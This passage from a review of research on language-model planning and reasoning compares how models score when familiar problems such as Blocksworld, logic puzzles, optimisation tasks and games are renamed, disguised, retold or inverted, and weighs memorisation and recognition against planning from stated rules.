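- In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the longest trip. Each distance d becomes m − d + s, where m is the largest distance and s a constant. A trip through n cities with original length L now has length n(m + s) − L, so the longest new trip is the shortest old one.

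An inverted problem is therefore equivalent to the original, but its wording is rather like a deceptive disguise. The problem looks like graph colouring, so a solver who applies the usual rule will get it wrong.

The table shows the percentage of 150 random instances of each problem that models solved optimally. The costumed figure is an average over the three stories.

| Model and method | Problem | Textbook | Costumed | Inverted |
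|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | Graph colouring | 60.0 | 55.3 | 0.7 |
| | Knapsack | 50.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| | Travelling salesman | 37.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, code for a solver | Graph colouring | 56.0 | 12.2 | 14.7 |
| | Knapsack | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| | Travelling salesman | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Graph colouring | 100.0 | 97.1 | 38.0 |
| | Knapsack | 62.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
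| | Travelling salesman | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | Graph colouring | 77.3 | 77.6 | 34.7 |
| | Knapsack | 28.7 | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| | Travelling salesman | 14.7 | 13.8 | 16.7 |

Duchnowski and colleagues report that standard models do better on textbook problems than on the other versions, often by more than 20 percentage points. That description fits the inverted problems much better than the costumed ones. Three standard models, four ways of prompting and three problems give 36 comparisons of each kind. Inverting the problem lowered the score by more than 20 points in 14 of them, while costumes, averaged over three stories, did so in only two. The median drop was about 13 points for inversion and 5.5 for costumes. The average can hide a story that lowered the score much more, but a sensible retelling generally lowered it only a little.

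That small loss is less consistent on harder problems. Duchnowski and colleagues built another set from instances that simple step-by-step rules of thumb fail to solve optimally. On this set, disguising the problem raised the score in 14 of the 36 comparisons. The researchers point out that these exceptions come mostly from methods that already do very badly on the textbook version.

Retelling the problem lowered GPT-4o's scores most when the model only had to write a program stating the problem for a separate solver to solve (the rows marked "code for a solver"). Its scores fell by 44 points in graph colouring and 37 in the travelling salesman problem. Perhaps the textbook wording leads GPT-4o to write a standard program it has seen many times, while the story about exes requires it to work out the constraints. DeepSeek-R1 had similar difficulty writing renamed Blocksworld rules for a solver.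 But Llama 3.1 70B wrote better programs for the retold version of graph colouring, getting 35% right compared with 14% for the textbook version.

Duchnowski and colleagues checked GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems against the normal rules, to see whether it got them wrong by overlooking the word "unconnected" and solving the familiar problem. With written reasoning, only 10% of those answers would have been optimal under the normal rules. GPT-4o solves about half of the textbook problems with written reasoning, so the share should have been much higher if it had simply been solving the familiar problem.

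The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 in thinking mode, did not show the same consistent advantage on the textbook version. On average, retelling a problem as a different story hardly changed their scores, except for R1 on travelling salesman problems, though some individual stories lowered scores by more than 20 points. Inverting the rule in graph colouring lowered R1's score from 100% to 38%. Evidently, a model can apply a familiar rule in an unfamiliar story and still fail when the rule changes but the wording stays familiar.

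Some of R1's lower scores may reflect the limit on the length of its reasoning more than the quality of that reasoning. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's failures on runs without the solver, and in 93 of them it had reached the limit before settling on an answer.

The researchers also told models which standard problem the new one resembled, the kind of hint that helped Gick and Holyoak's students. In most conditions the gap remained. So the main difficulty, at least for the standard models, was working out how the familiar problem applied rather than noticing the resemblance.

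### Logic puzzles with well-known answers

Small changes of wording have sometimes destroyed a model's performance on logic puzzles. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, used the Zebra and Einstein puzzles, which are well known and have solutions all over the web. Each puzzle gives a list of clues, such as that the dog's owner drinks coffee, and asks the solver to fill in a five-by-five grid in which each row is a category, such as pets or drinks.

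Beyer and Reed's set of puzzles, Mystery-Zebra, changes the items in two ways. One replaces one to five whole categories, so that drinks might become hobbies. The other keeps the categories and replaces everything in them, so yellow becomes azure. The logical form of every clue and its references to position stay the same. Beyer and Reed also made the phrasing more uniform and tested the effect of this separately by rephrasing the original puzzles without changing any items.

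The new words still make sense, although Beyer and Reed call this obfuscation. A person can have a hobby instead of a favourite drink, and a house can be azure instead of yellow. These versions are therefore closer to analogues than to Mystery Blocksworld, even though the researchers made them by swapping words.

On the original Einstein puzzle, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini filled in the grid almost perfectly. When all five categories changed, or when the categories stayed and only the items changed, they did about as well as random guessing, which gets 20% of the cells right. DeepSeek-R1 still did well with up to two categories changed, but got worse with more. In partly changed puzzles, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones.

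Unreadable prompts can't explain these failures. The most likely explanation is that the models remembered the published answer, or large parts of it. Beyer and Reed checked this for the open-weight models, which did about as well on the changed puzzles as on newly generated ones of the same size. But the evidence comes from only two puzzles, with three versions for each kind of change, and R1's good average on one kind came from a single successful attempt out of three.

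Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found that a new setting can also improve a model's score. They made small edits to well-known puzzles that made the answers obvious. One original puzzle has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, and proving this takes some mathematics. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon.

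Malek and colleagues then retold 64 of these trivial puzzles in new settings. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever supporters of two different teams meet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
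| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better after the retelling, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. Five points is only about three puzzles, so the smallest gains could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain gains in all nine models. Across the full set of 97 trivial puzzles, 31 of GPT-4o's wrong answers reproduced almost the entire solution to the original puzzle. This suggests that the retelling helped because the story about football fans was less likely to prompt that solution.

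The retold puzzles have the same logic as the trivial ones, but sometimes different numbers. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, drafted the retellings, and the researchers checked and sometimes edited them. Malek and colleagues did not retell the original, difficult puzzles, so their study doesn't show how much the models' good scores on those puzzles depended on memory.

Beyer and Reed's results are consistent with those of Malek and colleagues if familiar wording leads a model to recall a particular answer. New wording then hurts performance when the recalled answer was right and helps when it was wrong. This explanation is less likely for PlanBench, whose Blocksworld instances are randomly generated, because a model probably hadn't seen the solutions to most of them. It could still have learned a method or fragments of plans from other block problems.

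### Science questions with the same steps

A change of setting can also change what a solver needs to know. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) focuses on this effect, using 144 pairs of questions from different sciences. The questions in each pair are meant to need the same sequence of steps but different facts. In one pair, the first question asks for the pressure of a gas and the second asks for the acidity of a solution. Both require the solver to recall a formula, put in the values and calculate.

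The gas question and the acidity question have been called isomorphic, but they match much less closely than two versions of a planning task. The gas question needs only multiplication and division (P = nRT/V), while the acidity question needs a square root and a logarithm (pH = −log √(K_a C)). A model that gets the first right and the second wrong may have failed to recall the formula or made a mistake with the logarithm. The prompts also don't supply the formulas, whereas a planning prompt can state all the rules.

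To find out what reasoning modes improve, Abdaljalil and colleagues compared five reasoning models or modes with their standard counterparts. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning version answered a question correctly and the standard one did not. They argued that if the reasoning version had become better at the shared steps, it should gain on both questions in a pair. Across the five comparisons, there were 69 cases in which the reasoning version gained on at least one question in a pair. In 63 of them (91.3%), it gained on only one. They conclude that most of the benefit depended on subject knowledge.

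The count doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose the standard model answers the acidity question correctly but misses the gas question, and the reasoning model gets both right. The reasoning model can't improve on the acidity question, so the pair counts as evidence for subject knowledge, even if better reasoning solved the gas question. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound for reasons like this.

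Gains were also rare, so few pairs would have had gains on both questions. If gains on the two questions in a pair were unrelated, the paper's counts imply that about two pairs would have shown both. Six did, which is a small number but suggests some improvement that the paired questions share.

About 23% of the requests in the study returned no valid response, often because the model ran out of space. The standard versions were also told to think step by step, so the study compared two amounts of reasoning. Turning on the reasoning mode made almost no difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with scores of 61.8% and 62.2%. The study supports the claim that two questions with similar steps can differ in difficulty more strongly than the claim that reasoning modes mainly retrieve facts.

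### Original, disguise and analogue together

The effect of retelling a problem in sensible words seems to depend on what the original wording gave the model. The effect was large when the original wording came with a complete answer, as in the Einstein puzzle, and usually small when the model had to work out each instance, as with the disguised optimisation problems. For planning, the evidence for a small effect comes mainly from Gemini 3 Pro and one family of block problems. Older models might have lost more, but *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* doesn't include the scores for discs and pegs needed to check this.

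None of these studies tests a model on the original, a disguise and an analogue of the same planning instances. Bohnet and colleagues use the original and an analogue, while PlanBench uses the original and two disguises. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did modestly worse with random strings as names, but they used different problems, so their result doesn't show whether Gemini plans better with a graph than with meaningless names.

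Malek and colleagues compared meaningful and meaningless words on the same kind of task, though it was a logic task with no story to retell. Models had to pick the correct negation of a formula whose terms were single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 characters. On the most complex formulas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80% with letters, 82% with film words and 62% with random strings. GPT-4o scored 40%, 23% and 38%. Compared with random strings, film words helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o.

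*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* includes an analogue of Tower of Hanoi and a disguised version of Blocksworld. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 46% of the three-number Tower of Hanoi problems and 7.8% of the Blocksworld problems in the deceptive disguise. The sensible wording of the Tower of Hanoi problems may have helped, but the two puzzles also differ in their rules and the length of their plans, so we can't tell from the scores how much the wording mattered.

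## Whether success under renaming comes from the rules or from recognising the problem

A model can produce a correct plan for a disguised problem in two ways. It can take the new words as they are and work out from the stated rules which actions are possible and what they lead to. Or it can recognise the familiar problem behind the new words, plan as it would for that one, and translate the plan back. Both ways can produce the same list of actions, so the score alone doesn't show which one the model used.

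Whether a model succeeds by using the rules or by recognising the problem mattered less when models failed on nearly every disguised problem. Reasoning models now solve many of them, but a model that recognises Blocksworld can use what it already knows about the problem, which renaming was meant to prevent.

A solver can still recognise a renamed problem from the form of its rules, which renaming leaves intact. Under any names, Blocksworld has one predicate that applies to no object, three that apply to one and one that applies to two. Its four actions form two pairs that undo each other, and every action switches the objectless predicate ("the hand is empty") on or off. Someone who knows the standard planning problems could identify Blocksworld from this description. They would then know that they can solve every instance by putting all the blocks on the table and building the goal towers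 from the bottom up. A solver who didn't recognise the problem would have to discover that method or search for a plan.

### Competition problems with random names

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three reasoning models on much larger problems than PlanBench's. They took eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. Blocksworld tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks, compared with three to five in PlanBench. The other domains involve making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), painting floor tiles (Floortile), running a lift (Miconic), directing planetary rovers (Rovers), pushing boxes (Sokoban), collecting spanners to tighten nuts (Spanner) and delivering packages (Transport).

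Each model had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains, Gripper and Logistics. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects. VAL checked the plans. For comparison, the researchers ran LAMA, a strong symbolic planner, for up to 30 minutes per task and counted the first plan it found.

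The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each system solved, first in the original wording and then in the disguised wording. LAMA's scores are the same in both.

| Domain | LAMA | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 19 → 3 | 21 → 28 | 21 → 12 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 33 → 28 | 38 → 25 | 38 → 33 |
| Floortile | 10 | 5 → 0 | 6 → 5 | 10 → 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 27 → 14 | 23 → 9 | 35 → 28 |
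| Rovers | 34 | 9 → 5 | 6 → 8 | 14 → 10 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 10 → 0 | 9 → 5 | 15 → 7 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 → 34 | 30 → 39 | 45 → 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 16 → 9 | 22 → 27 | 27 → 21 |
| Total (of 360) | 204 | 157 → 93 | 155 → 146 | 205 → 152 |

GPT-5 solved one more task than LAMA in the original wording. When the tasks were disguised, GPT-5 kept about three-quarters of its score and R1 kept about three-fifths, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer tasks overall.

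That small loss is the net result of Gemini solving 23 more tasks under the disguise in four of the domains and 32 fewer in the other four. Familiar words may sometimes have misled it, or a single attempt per task may give unstable scores. Either way, its nearly unchanged total doesn't show that it planned equally well in both wordings.

In November 2025, the researchers concluded that language models "still rely on token semantics" (the ordinary meanings of names), though less than earlier models had. They later revised the paper, adding newer and older models, and retitled it *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. In the revised version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were disguised, compared with 53 fewer for GPT-5. The emphasis therefore moved from how much models depend on meaningful names to how well the best ones plan without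 them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a model can read random strings and plan with them. GPT-4.1, which has no long reasoning phase, solved 20 tasks in the original wording and none in the disguised version, the same pattern that Valmeekam and colleagues found in GPT-4. Without Gemini's results, this pattern would suggest that random strings make a problem unreadable.

### Naming the hidden domain

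Corrêa and colleagues also report evidence of recognition. In four of the eight disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport), Gemini 3.1 Pro named the original domain in its reasoning, despite the random strings. The standard prompt states the domain's name, but the researchers presumably removed it from the disguised version, since Gemini would otherwise have named all eight. A label left in by mistake can spoil such a test. For example, the fully renamed prompt used by Debnath and colleagues still contained a comment about blocks.

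Gemini did not name Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner when they were disguised. It solved four fewer tasks in Childsnack than it did without the disguise, and one fewer in each of the other three. That is a total loss of seven tasks, the same as in the domains it named. If it could solve disguised problems only by recognising them, it should have lost many more in the four domains it did not name. This is the best evidence so far that a model can solve large disguised problems from their rules.

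The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can recognise a problem without naming it. Its reasoning might follow the usual method for a lift problem without mentioning lifts. It might also name a domain but not use the name. With one attempt per task, losing one task in a domain is hardly different from losing none.

In some domains, a solver also gains little from recognising the problem. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write one program that solves every task in a domain. GPT-4o's best programs for Miconic and Spanner solved all the test tasks. Most of the successful programs the researchers examined worked through the goals in a loop. A strong model could find such a method from the rules in a few steps, even with the names changed. Sokoban, which Gemini did name, has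 no simple method that always works, since one bad push can trap a box for good.

In the 2025 results, the effect of the disguise varied with the domains. In the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro later named, GPT-5's score fell from 73 to 43 under the disguise, and R1's fell from 50 to 12. In the other four, GPT-5 fell from 132 to 109 and R1 from 107 to 81. Both models lost a much larger share of their successes in the first group. Familiar names may have helped them more there, or the planning may have been harder, leaving them less able to cope with unfamiliar symbols. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score instead rose from 58 to 65 in the first group and fell from 97 to 81 in the second.

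*EvoPlan* (2026) gives some evidence of recognition in older models. It includes a version of Blocksworld that renames the actions and their rules but states the goal in ordinary words. GPT-4o solved 34% of the problems in the original wording, 27% in this mixed version and none in either of the fully disguised versions. To use the goal in the mixed version, it had to connect words such as "on" with a relation that had a different name in the rules. A few familiar words seem to have been enough for it to make that connection and find a plan. The evidence would be weaker if the new names were near-synonyms of the original terms, which would have made the connection easy.

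Recognising a problem doesn't guarantee solving it. Obadinma and Zhu found that DeepSeek-R1 could often translate misleading names into ordinary ones, even for vocabularies in which it had failed to plan. They also compared R1's internal activity, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, for the original and renamed descriptions of Go To Object. The difference between the two stayed fairly steady in the middle layers and grew sharply near the end. They suggest that R1 may understand both descriptions in a similar way but become unstable when it has to decide what to do. The evidence for this is weak, because a steady difference can still be large, and the last layers also prepare the model's next words, which would differ between the two vocabularies anyway.

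### The extra reasoning that a disguise requires

Reasoning models often write much more before answering when a problem is disguised. Corrêa and colleagues found that, on the tasks it solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer) when the tasks were disguised. They think the extra computation makes up for the loss of meaningful names. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used more tokens on disguised tasks.

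In Obadinma and Zhu's Blocksworld tests, R1's output was about 80% longer with random words than with the original names, and more than twice as long with the optimised names. But in Go To Object, the output was about a quarter shorter with the optimised names. A harder vocabulary therefore doesn't always make a model think for longer, and sometimes the model seems to give up early.

The type of disguise affects the cost too. In *EvoPlan*, a language model proposes and repairs plans while symbolic programs check them. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, this system produced the following results on 100 Blocksworld instances:

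| Version | Tokens used | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 256,500 | 100% |
| Random strings | 301,100 | 100% |
| Deceptive words | 363,100 | 76.7% |
| New names in the rules, ordinary words in the goal | 398,800 | 98% |

With random strings, the system solved every problem using 17% more tokens. It used 42% more with deceptive words and still failed on nearly a quarter of the problems, as one would expect if the model had to keep setting aside the ordinary meanings of words like "attack". The system used the most tokens on the mixed version, perhaps because the model had to match two vocabularies, but it solved almost all of those problems.

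The extra tokens a model uses on a renamed problem don't show whether it recognised the problem, because both methods take more text than planning in familiar words. A model that works from the rules has to keep looking up what each symbol does, while one that recognises Blocksworld has to work out which string means "clear" and then translate every step of its plan back into strings. The model's written reasoning is better evidence, provided it reflects how the model found the plan.

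The extra length is some evidence that the high scores don't come from memorising the disguised problems and their answers. A model that had memorised them would probably not write so much more about them.

### High scores on a disguise that models may have seen

Some models now solve almost all of PlanBench's disguised problems without help from a planner. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models alone and as part of a system that writes PDDL and passes it to a symbolic planner. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

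| PlanBench problems | Gemini 3 Flash alone | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots, original wording | 99.2 | 21.3 | 90.0 |
| Logistics, original wording | 96.8 | 49.3 | 100 |
| Logistics, deceptive disguise | 97.5 | 7.3 | 100 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.0 | 33.3 | 100 |

Gemini 3 Flash did as well on disguised Logistics problems as on ordinary ones. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only a small share of even the ordinary ones.

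But PlanBench's disguises have been public since 2022. A model trained more recently may have read about Mystery Blocksworld, including what "province" and "craves" stand for. It would then recognise the disguise by its words, without comparing its rules with those of Blocksworld. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence of planning from rules than Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, which came from new tasks with random strings in place of names.

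GPT-5.4's scores are hard to interpret. Goh and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 solved 98.1% of Blocksworld problems in the deceptive disguise, so 33.3% for its successor is surprisingly low. The marking may be part of the reason. La Malfa and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each answer corresponded to a reference plan. A problem can have several valid plans, and the judge may reject a correct plan because it differs from the reference, or accept a plan that contains an illegal step. When they repeated the judging on the same GPT-5.4 answers, the score for Mystery Blocksworld varied by six percentage points. This variation is too small to explain the whole difference, but repeating the judging would not reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time.

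GPT-5.4 also did badly on Depots, which is not disguised, so unfamiliar words can't be its only difficulty. With a planner, it scored perfectly on both disguises. This suggests that it could turn the renamed rules into accurate PDDL, at least with several rounds of correction, and that trouble reading the rules was not what held it back.

Even studies from late 2026 mostly test older models. Obadinma and Zhu's November study used DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, so it provides little evidence of how well the newest systems solve disguised problems.

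### Renamed games

Games have a wider range of rules than the standard planning domains. The 35 games that Świechowski and colleagues renamed come from General Game Playing, a research programme on software that can play any game from a description of its rules. The table shows how often each of the four models gave exactly the right position after five moves.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words |
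|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Świechowski and colleagues argue that the stronger models' successes did not depend on having seen similar game descriptions in training, because they still did well when the names carried no meaning. That conclusion fits the two Gemini models better than the other two. It also depends on new names hiding a game's identity, but a model could recognise a renamed version of chess by its pieces and their moves.

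Knowing chess and checkers well may have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise them despite the placeholders. With placeholders, its score fell only from 65% to 55% in chess and rose from 65% to 90% in checkers, while it fell from 80% to 15% in platformJumpers, a much less famous game. However, its score also fell from 100% to 65% in a version of Bomberman and from 50% to 20% in Snake, both well-known games. Each score seems to be based on about 20 positions, so differences between games are uncertain.

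Renaming lowered accuracy more when the sequence of moves was longer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between the original names and placeholders was 9 percentage points after one move and 18 after ten. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble keeping track of symbols without familiar words. But the gap might widen simply because errors compound over moves, as they do over the steps of a plan. If a model were 99% accurate per move with the original names and 97% with placeholders, the gap would grow from 2 points after one move to about 17 after ten.

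Following given moves is easier than planning because the model doesn't have to choose the moves. Models also had to list every legal move in a position. With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact list in 84% of cases, compared with 96% when it only had to work out the result of one given move. The study compared the three kinds of renaming only on the task with five given moves, so it doesn't show how much new names affect a model's choice of moves.

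### Whether recognition is a shortcut

People who regard recognition as a shortcut can point out that McDermott's original purpose was to check that planners were general-purpose. Suppose one entrant in 1998 had matched the form of the rules to a stored list of known domains, then run a program written by hand for that domain. It would have solved his disguised problems because it ignored the names, but it would also have been the kind of specialised program he wanted to detect. A language model that identifies Blocksworld and applies a method learned from textbooks is in a similar position, so we can't infer from its success how it would do in a domain missing from the textbooks.

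Recognising a problem can also cause mistakes. In some small versions of checkers, the written rules keep only the black squares in the description of the position after the first move. Gemini models often kept the white squares too. A real board doesn't lose its white squares, so the models may have relied on what they knew about checkers instead of the rules they were given. Similarly, if a disguised problem had one changed rule, a model could recognise the problem and break the new rule by applying the usual method.

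Recognising a familiar problem behind random strings requires more than memory, because the model has to match the two problems by their rules alone, at least well enough to identify the domain. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to notice a useful analogy until someone gave them a hint. A model that notices one without a hint, and from far fewer clues, has generalised from the structure of problems it has seen.

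Recognising the problem also gives a model a method, but not a finished plan. The competition tasks were new, and some needed hundreds of steps. A model that knows how to rebuild towers of blocks still has to apply the method to a particular arrangement, keep track of every block and write each action using the right strings. A model that recognises Sokoban still has most of the work to do. Experts also rely on recognition, and a programmer who sees that a timetable is a graph-colouring problem and uses a standard algorithm has still understood the timetable.

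Which side is right depends on what the score is meant to show. A model that recognises a renamed problem by its structure has no familiar words to use, so its success supports the claim that its planning doesn't depend on them. But success in a recognised domain is poor evidence that the model can plan in any domain from a statement of the rules. The retrieval view combined these two claims, which made little difference for models like GPT-4 that could neither recognise a disguised problem nor plan within it. The distinction matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its results strongly support the first claim, while the evidence for the second comes mainly from the four domains it didn't name.

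### Domains with no known original

A newly invented domain would test the second claim more directly, because the model could not have learned a method for that domain in training. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes a program that generates such domains at random, varying the types of objects, the number of objects each fact involves, the conditions and effects of the actions, and the goal. A planning program checks the answers. Lacombe and colleagues believe their generator is the first to create new planning domains instead of new instances of old ones.

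GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set to low, attempted 200 problems at each of two difficulty levels, and both levels were challenging for it. The problems came from a domain unknown to GPT-5 and used numbered placeholders such as "action_0" and "fluent_0", which are meaningless and easy to confuse. Its failures could have come from either the domain or the names. The low effort setting also matters, since disguised problems usually take more reasoning.

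Random domains may also lack the features that make planning difficult. In the example Lacombe and colleagues give, the goal is to make the same fact true of two objects, and one action does this for any object, so the plan is to apply that action to each object in either order. Blocksworld is harder because one step can undo or block another. A random domain tests planning only if its actions interfere in similar ways.

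People can also invent domains with meaningful names. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) combines two new domains with three others. In one of the new domains, the solver assigns work to servers with limited capacity. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to give a complete plan in advance. This figure covers all five domains, so it doesn't show whether the new ones were harder. An invented domain can also have parts that a model already knows how to handle. The server domain, for example, resembles familiar problems about packing things into containers.

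Stein and colleagues tested seven known domains in their original wording, in a new setting and with numbered names, keeping the structure the same. One new setting replaces a ferry carrying cars between ports with a squirrel carrying nuts between trees. GPT-4o's programs solved an average of 76% of the tasks in the original wording, 76% in the new settings and 35% with numbered names. For the ferry domain, the three scores were 100%, 100% and 1%.

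GPT-4o therefore didn't need the usual names to write a good program, so it was probably not just repeating a published solution. But it did need names that made sense, and it usually failed to find the same structure when the names were numbered. The averages come from only three runs per domain, and some domains showed the opposite pattern. In Hiking, GPT-4o solved 33% of the tasks with the original wording and 67% with numbered names. GPT-4o was also writing programs that it could correct after trying them on examples, which is a different task from writing a single plan.

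The most informative test would compare a new domain with a disguised familiar one of similar difficulty, using random strings as names in both. If Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well in both, recognition could explain little of its success. If it did much worse in the new domain, its scores on disguised competition problems would have depended largely on already knowing their domains.

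## Whether planning skill learned in one vocabulary carries to another

Outsiders can't list the planning problems in the training data of GPT-5 or Gemini, so they can always dispute what such a model had learned before it was tested on a disguised problem. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by training a model on planning problems they choose. They then know which words and domains those problems used, and they can change either one in the test. Most of the models trained this way are small, so the scores are better evidence about the effects of training than about what the best current systems can do.

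### A model that went back to its old words

In a study published in December 2024, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a finished language model, Qwen2-7B, on planning problems. They gave it 4,000 solved problems from each of eight domains, written in English in the style of PlanBench, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. They then tested it on 200 new problems of each kind and counted both valid plans and executable ones, which need not reach the goal.

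| Test problems | Valid | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans as long as in training | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Blocksworld, plans of 17 to 32 actions | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| Tower of Hanoi, not in training | 0% | 35% |
| Storage, not in training | 0% | 1% |
| Blocksworld, deceptive disguise | 0% | 0% |
| Logistics, disguised | 0% | 0% |

In the disguised Blocksworld problems, the model tended to answer with the original actions, such as "put down object 1", instead of the new ones, even when the researchers supplied the first step of the plan. Weak search doesn't explain why it used actions that the prompt never mentioned. A model that understood the new rules but searched badly would have written "feast" and "attack" in a poor order. Some of its plans would probably have been executable by luck, as some of the tested model's plans were for the longer problems and the Tower of Hanoi.

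When the model answered a disguised problem with Blocksworld actions, it was writing plausible plans about blocks instead of solving the problem it was given. Huang and colleagues saw no sign that it had found the right plan and merely used the wrong vocabulary. The actions often formed an executable sequence, but their objects did not correspond one to one with those in the disguised problem. "Object 1" appeared in neither version.

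The training probably encouraged this habit. Every Blocksworld problem in the training set came with the same rules, so the model could ignore them and predict the plan from the start state and goal alone. Huang and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the prompts to discourage reliance on fixed wording. In the two unfamiliar domains, the share of executable plans rose from 20.1% to 75.5%, and it reached 100% when the model also learned to write out the conditions and effects of each action. None of those plans was valid, and moving one disc back and forth would count as executable, but the model was at least using the new actions legally. Under the disguises, the shares of executable and valid plans both stayed at zero in all eleven combinations of training methods. Five attempts per problem produced no valid plan either.

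The disguised prompt printed in the paper keeps the phrase "from on top of another object", which may have hinted at blocks. It also wrongly defines a province as an object that craves nothing, instead of an object that nothing craves, and the start state contradicts the printed definition. This mistake could confuse any solver, but it doesn't explain why the model went back to using "put down". The model's knowledge of Blocksworld was tied to the words it had practised with.

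### Training on names that keep changing

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (January 2026) describes a similar experiment with a smaller model (1.7 billion parameters), using PDDL instead of English. The researchers trained the model on 40,000 solved problems, 4,000 from each of ten competition domains. The model then gave valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

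The model's plans for Rover and Briefcase used correct PDDL, gave actions the right types of object and seldom broke a precondition, and this time the model did not fall back on old action names. But the plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model could follow the new rules well enough to choose legal actions, but it had not learned a general way to choose actions that lead to a goal. Results from two domains and one small model can't establish that fine-tuning never teaches this. Corrêa and colleagues also found that frontier models without such fine-tuning solved many disguised competition tasks.

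To find out how much the names had helped, the researchers trained another copy of the model with arbitrary symbols for all actions, predicates, objects and types. The symbols changed with every problem, so the model had to get their meanings from the rules each time. For example, "a_0" might mean loading a truck in one Transport problem and driving it in the next. The researchers gradually raised the share of renamed problems from none at the start of training to all at the end. The test problems also used new symbols.

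They also trained a copy that kept the ordinary names but wrote its plans in a compact format, without step numbers, brackets or an end marker. The table shows the percentage of each copy's plans that were valid, with 100 test problems per domain.

| Domain | Ordinary names | Changing symbols | Ordinary names, compact format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 |
| Childsnack | 91 | 90 | 95 |
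| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 |
| Floortile | 100 | 93 | 73 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| Average | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 |

The researchers conclude from the 11.5-point fall that the model was highly sensitive to surface wording, but Maintenance alone accounts for 9.8 of those points. The average across the other nine domains fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%. The researchers can't tell whether the Maintenance score collapsed because the names had lost their meaning or because they now changed from one problem to the next.

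The compact format changed no names but lowered the average by almost as much. Again, most of the loss came from one domain, Blocksworld, where the score fell from 90% to 4%. The Blocksworld score was already unstable in ordinary training, at 96%, 50% and 90% after one, two and three passes through the data. Each version was trained only once, so a collapse in one domain may be an accident of training. Further training that rewarded valid plans brought the Blocksworld score in the compact format back up to 92%.

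In most of the ten domains, a small model learned to plan about as well with symbols that changed every time as with ordinary names. Huang and colleagues' larger model, trained on one fixed vocabulary, failed completely when the problems were disguised. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that a model comes to depend on particular words when its training never varies them. A direct test would give renamed problems to the copy of the small model trained on ordinary names, but the paper on that model doesn't report one.

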